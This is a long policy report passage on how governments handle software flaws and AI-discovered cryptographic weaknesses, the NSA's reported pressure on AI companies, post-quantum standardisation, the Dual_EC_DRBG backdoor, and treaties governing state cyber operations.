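| US Vulnerabilities Equities Process | Government agencies | A board of other agencies | After obtaining a flaw that is new and not public |
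| China's 2021 regulations | Makers of network products | The industry ministry | Within 48 hours |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products | A national response team and ENISA | Within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using the flaw |

The American process applies to flaws that the government itself finds. If an agency finds the hole in the X-ray program, it submits the flaw to a board that includes intelligence agencies, the military and civilian departments such as Commerce and Treasury. The board considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how useful it would be for spying, and what would happen to American companies and alliances if the secret came out. Under the White House's 2017 charter, the board discloses a flaw unless there is an overriding reason to keep it secret. Each year, the board reviews the flaws it has kept secret.

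*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) argues that the process is tilted towards secrecy. The design of the process gives this some support, since the NSA runs the secretariat and also benefits from the flaws the board keeps. Agreements with outside partners can also limit what the government may disclose. The public has little information for judging the results. The government has reported that it disclosed 39 flaws under the process in 2023, but not how many it kept.

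Under China's rule, the state learns of flaws much earlier. A company that learns of a flaw in its own product has to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, usually long before it has a patch. The rule also forbids people to pass details of unpublished flaws to foreigners other than the product's maker. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business told the American maintainers of Log4j, which is free software, about a very serious flaw in it. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company had not told the government promptly.

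Cary and Del Rosso (2023), in the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand*, found that the ministry shares reports of flaws with bodies connected to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. This doesn't prove that Chinese spies use the flaws in attacks, but it gives them an opportunity to do so that a company's foreign customers cannot see. A manufacturer that sells the X-ray program in Shanghai and Boston might have to tell Beijing about a flaw in the Boston hospital's server before telling the hospital.

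The European duty, which began on 11 September 2026, is narrower and covers only flaws that someone is already exploiting, so officials do not receive a list of every unpatched flaw. The manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours, more detail within 72, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. While lawmakers were negotiating the act, more than 50 security experts warned in an open letter that dozens of government agencies could gain access to a live database of unpatched software. The final law lets a national team delay sharing a report when doing so would be dangerous. The act also excludes products covered by EU medical-device law, so an X-ray program that doctors use for diagnosis may fall outside it.

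The United States also has a clearinghouse for flaws, called Gold Eagle. A clearinghouse can help most with duplicates. If thirty companies run similar models on the same image library, its maintainer could get thirty reports of one missing check. A central office can combine the reports and tell all thirty companies when the patch is ready. But the office then holds a list of unpatched flaws that attackers would want to steal. A foreign manufacturer considering any American clearinghouse would mainly want to know whether the NSA can read a report before the patch exists. A rule that only people working on repairs may see unpatched flaws would make the clearinghouse much easier to trust.

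### How long does a secret flaw stay secret?

A government that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else finding it. Two studies from 2017 gave very different estimates of that risk. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Ablon and Bogart, studied more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that outsiders would discover about 5.7% of a stockpile in a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,000 flaws in software such as web browsers and Android, and estimated that at least two parties independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

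If a government holds 1,000 flaws and others find a share r of the remaining ones each year, the number still secret after t years is:

1,000 × (1 − r)ᵗ

The last row of the table is an assumption about what could happen if a rival ran a similar AI model on the same software.

| Annual rediscovery | Found by others in the first year | Still secret after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 57 | 746 |
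| 15% | 150 | 444 |
| 20% | 200 | 328 |
| 50% (assumed) | 500 | 31 |

The studies' results differ partly because they used different data. RAND studied flaws from a private stockpile and could count a rediscovery only if it became public, so the 5.7% would not include a flaw that a foreign spy agency also found and kept secret. The other study covered popular software that many people were searching for flaws at once, so its figure is probably higher than the rate for an obscure hospital program.

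The gap between the studies is large enough to reverse a decision. Suppose that keeping one flaw secret for a year brings intelligence worth 10 units, and that the country would suffer 100 units of harm if someone else found it. If the chance of rediscovery that year is 5.7%, the expected harm is 5.7 units, so keeping the flaw looks worthwhile. If the chance is 15%, the expected harm is 15 units, and the government should tell the manufacturer. This calculation overstates the harm from rediscovery, because some of the people who rediscover a flaw will report it and get it fixed, but it also leaves out the chance that someone steals the flaw, as the Shadow Brokers did.

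If both sides use similar models, the rate at which they find the same flaws should rise. A stockpile that a model found consists of flaws that such models are good at finding, so a rival's model is more likely to find them than flaws that a human expert needed years of unusual experience to find. Nobody has measured how much more likely, and 50% may be far too high or too low. AI also makes each secret flaw less valuable to the agency that holds it. If the NSA can find a replacement for a few thousand dollars, it loses less by disclosing one. Both changes favour disclosing flaws in most software that Americans use. The argument is weaker for software that only a rival uses, since Americans would suffer little if someone else found the flaw.

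### A weakness with no single maker

The ordinary procedure doesn't work well for cryptography. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve without a key. If someone finds a shortcut through one of those problems, every product that relies on it becomes weaker at once, and there is no single manufacturer to notify. Everyone who uses the method has to replace it, which takes years.

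Anthropic published its first discoveries of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a newer method for digital signatures, and the other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither affected a system in use, so publication helped cryptographers without giving criminals a usable attack.

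The later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies handled them very differently. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the Trump administration and the AI companies had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

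In the first official statement, on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, and that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The same day, the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods. It also called the discoveries a "significant threat", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* (2026). Both descriptions can be right, since a weakness could endanger military information that must stay secret for decades without immediately endangering bank accounts. But readers could not tell whether that was the explanation, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply.

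On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that the centre had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. He called it new and valid and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. He would not name the algorithms. Questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret were "for NSA", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. Britain knew more than most countries but still left the decision about publication to the United States.

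*Anthropic, OpenAI Confirm Cryptography Risk* (Alspach, 2026) notes that the Financial Times then identified Anthropic and OpenAI as the finders. The companies confirmed it on 5 December. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They did not say whether both had found the same weaknesses, which would have been useful evidence about rediscovery. They restricted access to the findings inside the companies, tightened security around their strongest models, and added safeguards against customers or staff using models to develop new attacks. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

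Without those dates, outsiders cannot tell how long these weaknesses have been kept secret. If Anthropic had reported an ordinary software flaw on 1 July, its 135-day limit would have run out in mid-November. The companies have given no comparable date for publishing them.

### Did the NSA stop the research?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic probably paused at least some of their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, though the evidence comes mostly from unnamed people. A Reuters report in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) cites two sources who said that all three companies had done so. One of them dated Anthropic's pause to October, and Google's work had almost stopped in November. VandeHei also reports a request to pause but found it unclear whether every company complied. According to Digg's account of a New York Times story, the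 agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that coordinated with it, which would restrict the research but not halt it completely.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA disputes accounts that it requested a pause. But *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) notes that the agency did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research. The companies' statement neither announced nor denied a pause.

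The agency is also considering longer-lasting rules, according to the Reuters sources. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, commercial users would find it harder to use AI to look for weaknesses, and the NSA would see significant findings first. The agency has shown the proposals to the companies, but it is unclear whether they would be legally binding or who would enforce them. The rules would be the strictest American limits on cryptography since the 1990s, when the government tried to control strong encryption programs and eventually failed.

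The first-look rule would resemble China's in that a spy agency could learn of a weakness before most of the people whose security depended on it. The American rule would cover only cryptography, while China's covers network products in general. But a weakness in a common cipher can affect more people than almost any flaw in a single product. The proposals as reported set no fixed limit on how long the NSA could hold a finding before telling civilian cryptographers. Such a limit would make the rule less like China's.

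### Should the work stop, or only the publication?

The argument for secrecy is much stronger for the encryption attack than for the X-ray program. A manufacturer can patch a missing length check in weeks, and publication then pressures hospitals to install the patch. Nobody can replace a common encryption method that fast. If the companies published their attack, any government with enough computers could use it for years while others were still replacing the method. Replacing it also doesn't protect messages that spies have already copied. The NSA has said that America's adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read later, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026).

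Officials had another reason to want the research itself to stop, as VandeHei reports that they feared China might steal the work and use it to make its own progress. Stopping the research would prevent the theft of new discoveries from the companies, which are responsible for their own security.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at MIT, accepts withholding details of flaws but opposes stopping the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports responsible disclosure and closer coordination with security agencies, particularly when people need time to prepare a remedy. But it argues that cryptography is strong because experts have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. If American researchers slow down, their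 adversaries can still find the same weaknesses. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest in demand for cryptography, though many people without that interest share her view. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports similar objections from large companies and independent experts.

Soghoian put it more bluntly to Reuters, saying, "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." This is true over many years, but the NSA may want to keep its lead for only a few. It is more useful to compare how long a pause delays a developer with how long others need to catch up. One Reuters source said the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months and cited estimates that Chinese models were only 90 days behind. On those figures, the pause used up about two thirds of the lead. It used up about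 40% if the lead was five months, the gap that Britain's AI Security Institute measured between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5. Both results are rough because neither gap measures skill at cryptography, but a two-month delay is not trivial on either estimate.

A pause makes sense if someone would steal the discovery from an American company before Chinese researchers made it themselves. That could be true for a few weeks, while the company moves the work to isolated machines and gives fewer people access. It becomes less likely the longer the pause lasts, because better security reduces the risk of theft while foreign research continues. Clearances would also exclude many of the people best able to help. American AI companies employ foreign experts, and one Reuters source said that some non-American cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

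Goldwasser's distinction therefore holds up well. The companies had good reason to withhold the method, and perhaps to stop briefly while they secured it. An open-ended halt is harder to justify, because defenders would not know which other methods were weak.

Keeping even just the details secret also causes problems. A bank that doesn't know which algorithm is affected cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. Soghoian argues that panic is an expensive way to carry out a major upgrade, and wants the government to brief outside cryptographers and let them speak publicly. They could confirm, for example, that a named method remained safe without describing the attack on another. But each method they cleared would narrow an attacker's search, and the PHP case suggests that attackers can do more with a hint than they used to. Briefing a small international group who could test the advice,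 without publishing a list of safe methods, would carry less of that risk.

### What the companies' chiefs want

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thinks the government should decide. In a podcast broadcast on 6 December, he called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and a special case because of the government's strong interest in encryption. He said officials were right to decide how companies do the work and "who sees what when". His position goes further than the statement OpenAI had signed the day before, which endorsed Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries.

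Anthropic's Dario Amodei backs a global pause in AI, but only if China takes part, according to Euronews' *Should governments, not AI companies, decide how to deal with AI's threat* (2026). The same condition would count against a pause in cryptography research that applied only to American companies. His position does not settle who should decide when to publish a flaw that someone has already found.

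Altman is right that a company should not make that decision alone. OpenAI cannot know which military systems rely on a method or who has been recording those systems' traffic, and it has its own reputation to protect. But "the government" in his answer is the US government, and a bank in Frankfurt or a hospital in Nairobi may rely on the same mathematics. The NSA, which also spies abroad, would decide how long such institutions remained unknowingly exposed. A civilian body such as NIST could at least set a date by which the NSA had to justify continued secrecy, as the equities board does each year for the flaws it keeps secret.

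## Can technical standards keep up and stay trusted?

AI is now finding weaknesses in encryption faster than organisations can replace it. NIST, the US standards agency, took almost eight years to choose its first encryption methods designed to withstand quantum computers, and governments have given themselves until about 2030 to adopt them in their most important systems. Trust is also a problem, because the NSA helped write an earlier standard that almost certainly contained a back door (a hidden way past the protection), and it now knows of weaknesses in current cryptography that it will not describe. No major standard specifies who may use an AI model that is good at hacking.

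### Who writes standards, and what makes them binding

A security standard is a public document that specifies how to do something safely, in enough detail that testers can check different companies' products and the products work together. When a hospital sends an X-ray to a specialist in another city, both computers probably follow TLS, the standard behind the padlock in a web browser. Several organisations write these standards.

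| Body | Who decides | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | A US government agency, after public comment | Encryption algorithms, security guidance |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, which vote by country | Ciphers, security management |
| IETF | Engineers who take part as individuals, by "rough consensus" | Internet protocols such as TLS |
| ETSI | Companies, governments and researchers, with national votes on European standards | Telecoms, AI security |
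| CEN and CENELEC | National standards bodies from 34 European countries | Products covered by EU law |

At ISO, a country proposes a project, experts draft the text, and the members comment and vote. A draft usually passes if two thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The whole process often takes about three years. The IETF doesn't count votes, but its engineers still needed four years and 28 drafts to finish TLS 1.3.

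Standards are voluntary, but governments can give companies strong reasons to follow them. Under EU laws such as the Cyber Resilience Act, officials presume that a product complies if its maker followed a European standard that the Commission has listed for the purpose. Governments also use their buying power. The White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of 22 June, directs officials to propose a rule that would make federal contractors meet NIST's encryption standards by the end of 2030. US agencies generally buy only encryption products that an accredited laboratory has tested. A company that wants to sell its X-ray program to a veterans' hospital therefore has little choice but to follow the relevant standards.

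### Eight years to choose an algorithm

Two computers that have never communicated need a shared secret key before they can encrypt anything. Public-key cryptography lets them agree on one even if someone is eavesdropping. It also lets a manufacturer sign a software update so that a hospital can check that it is genuine. Most systems use RSA or elliptic curves for these tasks, and a large enough quantum computer could break both. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with newer methods designed to resist attacks from such a computer.

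NIST published a report on the danger quantum computers pose to current encryption in April 2016, and that December it invited proposals from anyone in the world. Researchers sent 82, of which NIST accepted 69 for the first round. Over the next few years, the competitors tried to break one another's designs, as did other cryptographers. In July 2022 NIST chose four designs to standardize, and on 13 August 2024 it published standards for three: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2017), a list of its publications last updated in August 2026, still has no entry for a standard based on the fourth, Falcon.

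Much of that time was useful because it let researchers find flaws. Rainbow, a signature scheme, had reached the final round when Ward Beullens showed in February 2022 that a laptop could break its smallest version in a weekend. That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest version of SIKE, a key-agreement method that NIST had just kept for further study, in about an hour on one processor core. Cryptographers had studied the idea behind SIKE for eleven years. If NIST had finished in 2019, either scheme might have become a standard. SIKE could also have become one if Castryck and Decru had kept their attack to themselves.

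AI could shorten this testing. The research in which Mythos Preview found the weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a later NIST signature standard, took about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks AI has become good at this work at an ideal moment, because the world is choosing new algorithms anyway. That is more encouraging for designs still in a competition than for elliptic curves, which billions of devices already use.

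### The deadlines keep moving forward

In 2022 the US government set a goal of finishing the change to post-quantum cryptography by 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), a draft plan, proposed discouraging the old algorithms after 2030 and forbidding them after 2035. NIST still listed the plan as a draft in August 2026, after the June order had set earlier dates for the most important federal systems.

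*Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that American, British and Australian agencies and eight large technology companies joined the NSA's 2 December call to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own target from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems to finish sooner.

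| Who | What has to change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers for US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US civilian agencies | Key agreement in the most important systems | End of 2030 |
| US civilian agencies | Signatures in the same systems | End of 2031 |
| British organisations with valuable data or critical systems | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 |

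Otto (2026) reports the purchasing rule and Google's date in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026) notes that Britain did not change its date after the NSA's call, although its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now describes the work as urgent. Richard Horne, who runs the centre, said that most users should still take a "measured approach" (quoted in Otto, 2026). So two allied governments with access to the same secret discovery have given the public noticeably different advice.

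### Why replacement takes years

After NIST publishes a new algorithm, the IETF has to fit it into protocols, programmers have to add it to shared code libraries, and manufacturers have to put those libraries into products. Laboratories then test the products and customers install them. Both ends of a connection have to support the algorithm, so a hospital can't set its X-ray server to use only ML-KEM while the specialist's computer supports only elliptic curves.

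Progress on post-quantum cryptography is uneven. *Post-Quantum Cryptography Update on NIST Standard/Guidelines* (Regenscheid, March 2026) found broad adoption in TLS 1.3 of key agreement that combines old and new methods. It also found that TLS 1.2 had no post-quantum option and that work on post-quantum signatures for DNSSEC, which protects domain name lookups, had stalled. An organisation whose old machines support only TLS 1.2 has to move them to TLS 1.3 before it can adopt post-quantum algorithms.

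The size of keys and signatures is another obstacle. A public key for the smallest version of ML-DSA takes 1,312 bytes, about twenty times as many as the common elliptic-curve key. Its signature takes 2,420 bytes, compared with 384 for RSA at a similar level of security. Web servers can handle the extra data, but Regenscheid warns that satellite navigation and messages between cars have little room for it.

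Flaws in hardware are the hardest to fix. Many devices have a chip that checks the signature on each update before installation, and the manufacturer may have built the checking method permanently into the chip. If attackers learned to forge that signature, they could install their own software on a device such as an X-ray scanner, and no update could repair the chip. The NSA (2026) advises buyers to check first for permanently built-in methods, since the only remedy later may be new hardware.

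Delay also endangers the encrypted data that spies are storing to read later. The cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the danger as a simple inequality. If data must stay secret for x years, replacement takes y years, and a usable attack is z years away, then some data will be exposed when:

x + y > z

For example, a hospital might need to keep records secret for 20 years and take 4 years to change its encryption. If an attack can break the old encryption in 10 years, someone who copied the last records sent under it could read them 14 years too early. Changing in one year would reduce that to 11 years and leave fewer records exposed. Signatures are different because an attack first available in 2036 can't be used to install a bad update in 2027. This helps explain why the June order puts key agreement first.

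Anthropic and OpenAI can plan to finish much sooner partly because they run modern software and can change many of their servers themselves. Otto quotes Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor, who expects the work to be hardest for critical infrastructure and organisations short of money and staff. Keyfactor sells tools for this work, but hospitals fit his description well.

### The NSA's suspicious random numbers

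Encryption keys come from random numbers, so someone who can predict the numbers can read the messages. In 2006 NIST standardised four methods for generating random numbers. One, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was far slower than the others.

The method uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. It produces its output from s × Q and its next secret number from s × P. Anyone can see the output, but normally nobody can work backwards from it to s. Whoever chose the points, however, could have chosen them so that P = d × Q for a number d that only they knew. They could then take the output and calculate:

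d × (s × Q) = s × P

That gives the next secret number, and with it every later output. The method drops 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which a computer can do very quickly.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out publicly in 2007. They could not tell whether anyone knew d, and NIST kept the standard. Manufacturers could generate their own points, but they had to use the NSA's to get government certification. In September 2013, news reports based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that the NSA had deliberately promoted a weak standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the method, and in April 2014 it removed the method from its draft revision.

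The NSA has never published d or admitted knowing it, but the design, the unexplained points and the documents together make a back door very likely. The design also helped an intruder attack Juniper Networks, which used the method in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 the intruder secretly replaced that Q with another, and whoever knew the matching d could decrypt customers' private connections until Juniper found the change in 2015.

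### Ciphers that allies refused

The NSA designed two families of ciphers, Simon and Speck, for small devices such as sensors, and the United States proposed them to ISO. Experts from several countries, including US allies such as Germany, Japan and Israel, objected. Some thought the agency had explained too little about its design choices. The NSA withdrew the weaker versions, but the ISO committee still dropped the project in April 2018.

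Nobody has published a practical attack on the full ciphers, and another ISO committee adopted both for radio tags later the same year. The refusal may therefore have deprived manufacturers of two good ciphers. It was still reasonable, because delegates can't test for an attack that only the designer knows, and other ciphers were available.

Secret knowledge can also improve a standard. When the US government adopted the DES cipher in 1977, critics suspected that the NSA had hidden something in the cipher's unexplained tables of numbers. Outsiders learned only around 1990 that the tables strengthened the cipher, when Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful new method of attack and the tables proved unusually resistant to it. IBM's designers had known of the method since 1974 and kept it secret after talking to the NSA. But the NSA had also favoured a key short enough for an organisation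 with very large computers to guess.

### How can a committee judge what it can't see?

Suppose twenty experts are about to vote on a cipher, and two of them know of an attack on it that their governments have classified. If those two stay silent, the others may approve a weak cipher. If they object without giving a reason, they reveal that something is wrong, and colleagues who remember Dual_EC_DRBG may suspect them of steering the committee towards a cipher they can break.

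Something similar is now happening in public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects two interpretations of the December warning. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that it affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the NSA's recommendations that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than believed, while RSA might do as a stopgap. If a bank trusts Valsorda's guess, it should replace its elliptic curves first, but it has no way to check whether he is right. The two AI companies don't say in their statement whether NIST's cryptographers have seen the details.

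A committee could test some claims about secret attacks without learning how they work. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), Green explains that a complete attack like the one on HAWK is easy to verify, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers keys. An NSA delegate could prove that such an attack exists without sharing the code. The committee would create ten new key pairs and give the delegate only the public keys, and the delegate would return the private ones.

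The test doesn't work for every attack, since some might require too many resources to demonstrate or only make a cipher somewhat weaker. For these, Green suggests computer-checked proofs, but experts still have to confirm that the proof is about the right statement, and reading it would usually reveal the method. Above all, the test can justify withdrawing an algorithm but can't restore trust in one, because a delegate who returns nothing has not shown that the cipher is safe.

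Anthropic handled another discovery much more openly that same week. Its models had found a new quantum attack on module lattices, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. On 16 November the company shared the work with several outside cryptographers, who published CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the 30th, the day the results came out.

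The attack reduces how much security is gained by increasing n, the size of each part of the lattice. Researchers previously believed that doubling n would roughly square an attacker's work. Under the new method, the work grows roughly like n raised to the power log n, so doubling n from 256 to 512 increases it only from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁸¹, ignoring some very large constants. But ML-KEM keeps n at 256 and gains strength by adding parts. CIRG estimates that even against the smallest version of ML-KEM, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Older attacks need far fewer, and they are already impractical.

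CIRG therefore recommended continuing the move to the new standards, at the highest security level each application can support. It also expects the attack to improve. Otto reports that Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run. Otto's article links the NSA's call to these papers, but Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses behind the call are unrelated to the papers. Readers could easily confuse the two, since only one came with an explanation.

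### Insurance against a bad algorithm

Organisations that don't know whom to believe can protect themselves with a hybrid, which combines two algorithms so that an attacker has to break both. CIRG encourages hybrids whose algorithms rely on different mathematics. The NSA doesn't require hybrids, because it trusts ML-KEM alone and thinks they add complexity. In 2025 the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein formally objected when an IETF group took up a draft for using ML-KEM by itself in TLS, and accused the NSA of pushing to remove a layer of protection.

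Bernstein's argument is stronger for most users. If the NSA is right about ML-KEM, a hybrid wastes a little computing power, but if the agency is wrong or dishonest, the second algorithm may protect the data. However, if Valsorda has guessed correctly, the usual hybrid of an elliptic curve and ML-KEM already depends mostly on ML-KEM, which makes it more urgent to finish standards based on other mathematics. In March 2025 NIST chose one such method, HQC, as a backup for ML-KEM.

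### China's separate programme

China is choosing its own post-quantum algorithms. In February 2025 its Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for new public-key methods, hash functions and ciphers. China already has national algorithms for current encryption and requires approved ones in many important systems. Its reluctance to depend on American standards is understandable after Dual_EC_DRBG. South Korea, an American ally, has also held its own competition.

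The White House order directs the State Department to encourage other countries to adopt NIST's algorithms. If the two sets of standards diverge, the manufacturer that sells its X-ray program in Boston and Shanghai will have to build, test and certify both. The additional code will introduce more mistakes, and fewer cryptographers will examine each algorithm. Other countries might also have to choose between the standards based on which power they fear less.

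Some divergence would be useful, because one mathematical discovery would be less likely to break every standard at once. That benefit would disappear if China also chose module lattices. ISO could limit the damage from divergence, since it has already adopted China's SM2 signatures and SM4 cipher alongside Western ones. Both countries would need to publish their designs and reasoning so that each could try to break the other's designs.

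### Standards for AI security

Most AI security standards cover how to protect AI systems from attackers. The main European one, ETSI EN 304 223, came out in January 2026 and sets 13 principles covering a system from design to disposal. Developers have to guard against poisoned training data and hidden instructions, control access to models and interfaces, and limit how fast outsiders can query a model if rapid querying would help them copy it. These rules could make weight theft and unauthorised distillation less common, but they don't help a developer decide whether a hospital, a lone researcher or a foreign ministry should get Mythos.

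ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, lets an auditor certify how a company manages AI in general. NIST's draft guidelines on misuse of dual-use models, revised in January 2025, come closer to addressing access. They cover cyber risks and list limiting some capabilities to trusted users as a possible safeguard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which is not a standard, also mentions giving vetted users access first. Neither document specifies what vetting should involve or who qualifies.

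A standard could specify how to check an applicant's identity, how long to keep records, how to test a model's filters, and how quickly to answer an appeal. A testing firm could then qualify once instead of satisfying Anthropic and OpenAI separately, and an outside auditor could check whether each company followed its own rules. But the engineers who write standards have no special authority to decide which countries deserve access. The companies with the most staff to send to meetings would have the most influence over the text, and they might write requirements that small competitors can't afford.

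### Faster without being careless

CIRG asks AI companies to share what they tried against each algorithm, which algorithms resisted, and how much effort they spent. If three companies each spent a month attacking HQC without success, NIST would have better grounds for trusting it. Sharing these results carries the same risk as briefing outside experts, because an algorithm's absence from the list of those that resisted would give attackers a hint. Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted a little of this risk by stating that their discoveries don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The risk is small for algorithms that nobody uses yet, so companies could publish all their results on those.

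Standards bodies can also withdraw an algorithm much faster than they can replace it. NIST ignored the problem with Dual_EC_DRBG for six years, but once it decided to act, it took only days to warn people against using the algorithm. NIST could adopt a rule that a credible attack on an algorithm triggers a public review within, say, 30 days. Choosing new algorithms should stay slow enough for researchers to find flaws before approval, as they did with SIKE. Testing finished products is a better place to save time, and the June order gave NIST until 19 December to speed that up.

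The most useful change is to build software that lets its owner switch cryptographic algorithms without rebuilding it, a property called cryptographic agility. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* (2026) recommends this because cryptography is now developing faster than people are used to. The NSA wants buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. Owners also need to know what cryptography their products contain, so the White House order calls for guidance by March 2027 on a machine-readable list for each product.

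Agility can also create a weakness. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many web servers and browsers into using deliberately weak encryption left over from the American export rules of the 1990s. The software could support new methods, but nobody had removed the old ones. A hospital therefore has to be able to turn an algorithm off as well as add one. If its X-ray scanner accepts only one signature method and that method can't be changed, the hospital may have to keep the scanner off the network until it can afford a replacement.

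## What do treaties and norms require of states?

No treaty bans governments from owning an AI model that is good at hacking or requires them to share one. Binding law restricts how states use such tools and requires many states to prosecute people who break into computers. Under norms, which are agreed rules of state conduct without legal force, governments should also stop malicious tools from spreading and encourage people to report vulnerabilities. Three declarations from November 2026 deal with AI directly, but only one has signatories, and it sets no deadlines.

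### What the UN Charter forbids

The UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force and lets a state defend itself against an armed attack. Its drafters had armies in mind, so lawyers mostly judge a cyber operation by its effects. If a foreign military exploited the missing length check in the hospital's X-ray program, and this shut down operating theatres and killed patients, most governments would probably call it a use of force. If the military only copied a general's scans, that would be spying, which international law doesn't generally prohibit, though the law of the hospital's country does.

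Many operations fall between these two. A state that disabled the hospital's computers to make another government change its trade policy would break the rule against intervention, which forbids coercion over matters a country may decide for itself. Governments disagree about whether merely entering a foreign computer is unlawful. France says this can violate sovereignty, while Britain has argued since 2018 that no separate rule on sovereignty applies to cyber operations.

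The law restricts possession much less. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that no rule limits a state's weapons unless the state has accepted it. No state has accepted a limit on exploits or AI models, so the NSA and its Chinese counterparts may hold as many as they like.

Sharing a tool can be unlawful in extreme cases. The International Court of Justice found that the United States had used force against Nicaragua by arming and training rebels, but not by funding them. By the same reasoning, a government that gave a militia a hacking model and taught it to black out a city could violate the UN Charter, even if it took no part in the attack itself. A state also shares responsibility if it knowingly helps another state commit a wrongful act. Neither rule would stop the United States from giving Japanese banks access to Mythos, or require it to give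 Kenyan banks access.

A state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions or under its control, but not normally for private companies. An intrusion by OpenAI would therefore not automatically count as an intrusion by the United States.

### Two treaties against cybercrime

The Budapest Convention, which the Council of Europe drew up in 2001, requires its members to outlaw hacking and help one another investigate it. The newer UN Convention against Cybercrime would place similar requirements on a wider group of countries, but it is not yet in force.

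| | Budapest Convention | UN Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted | 2001 | December 2024 |
| In force | Since 2004 | No, needs 40 ratifications |
| Support | 82 parties | 96 signatories, 3 ratifications |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| China and Russia | Not parties | Signed, not ratified |

The Budapest total is as of 2 June and comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). The UN figures are as of 4 December and come from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). Seventy-two countries signed the UN treaty at a ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025. Canada, India, Norway and Indonesia were among those that signed in 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. Signing does not bind a country to carry out the treaty,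 and the database lists only three countries that have ratified it: Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all between February and April 2026. The treaty is open for signature until 31 December, according to UNODC, the UN's crime office.

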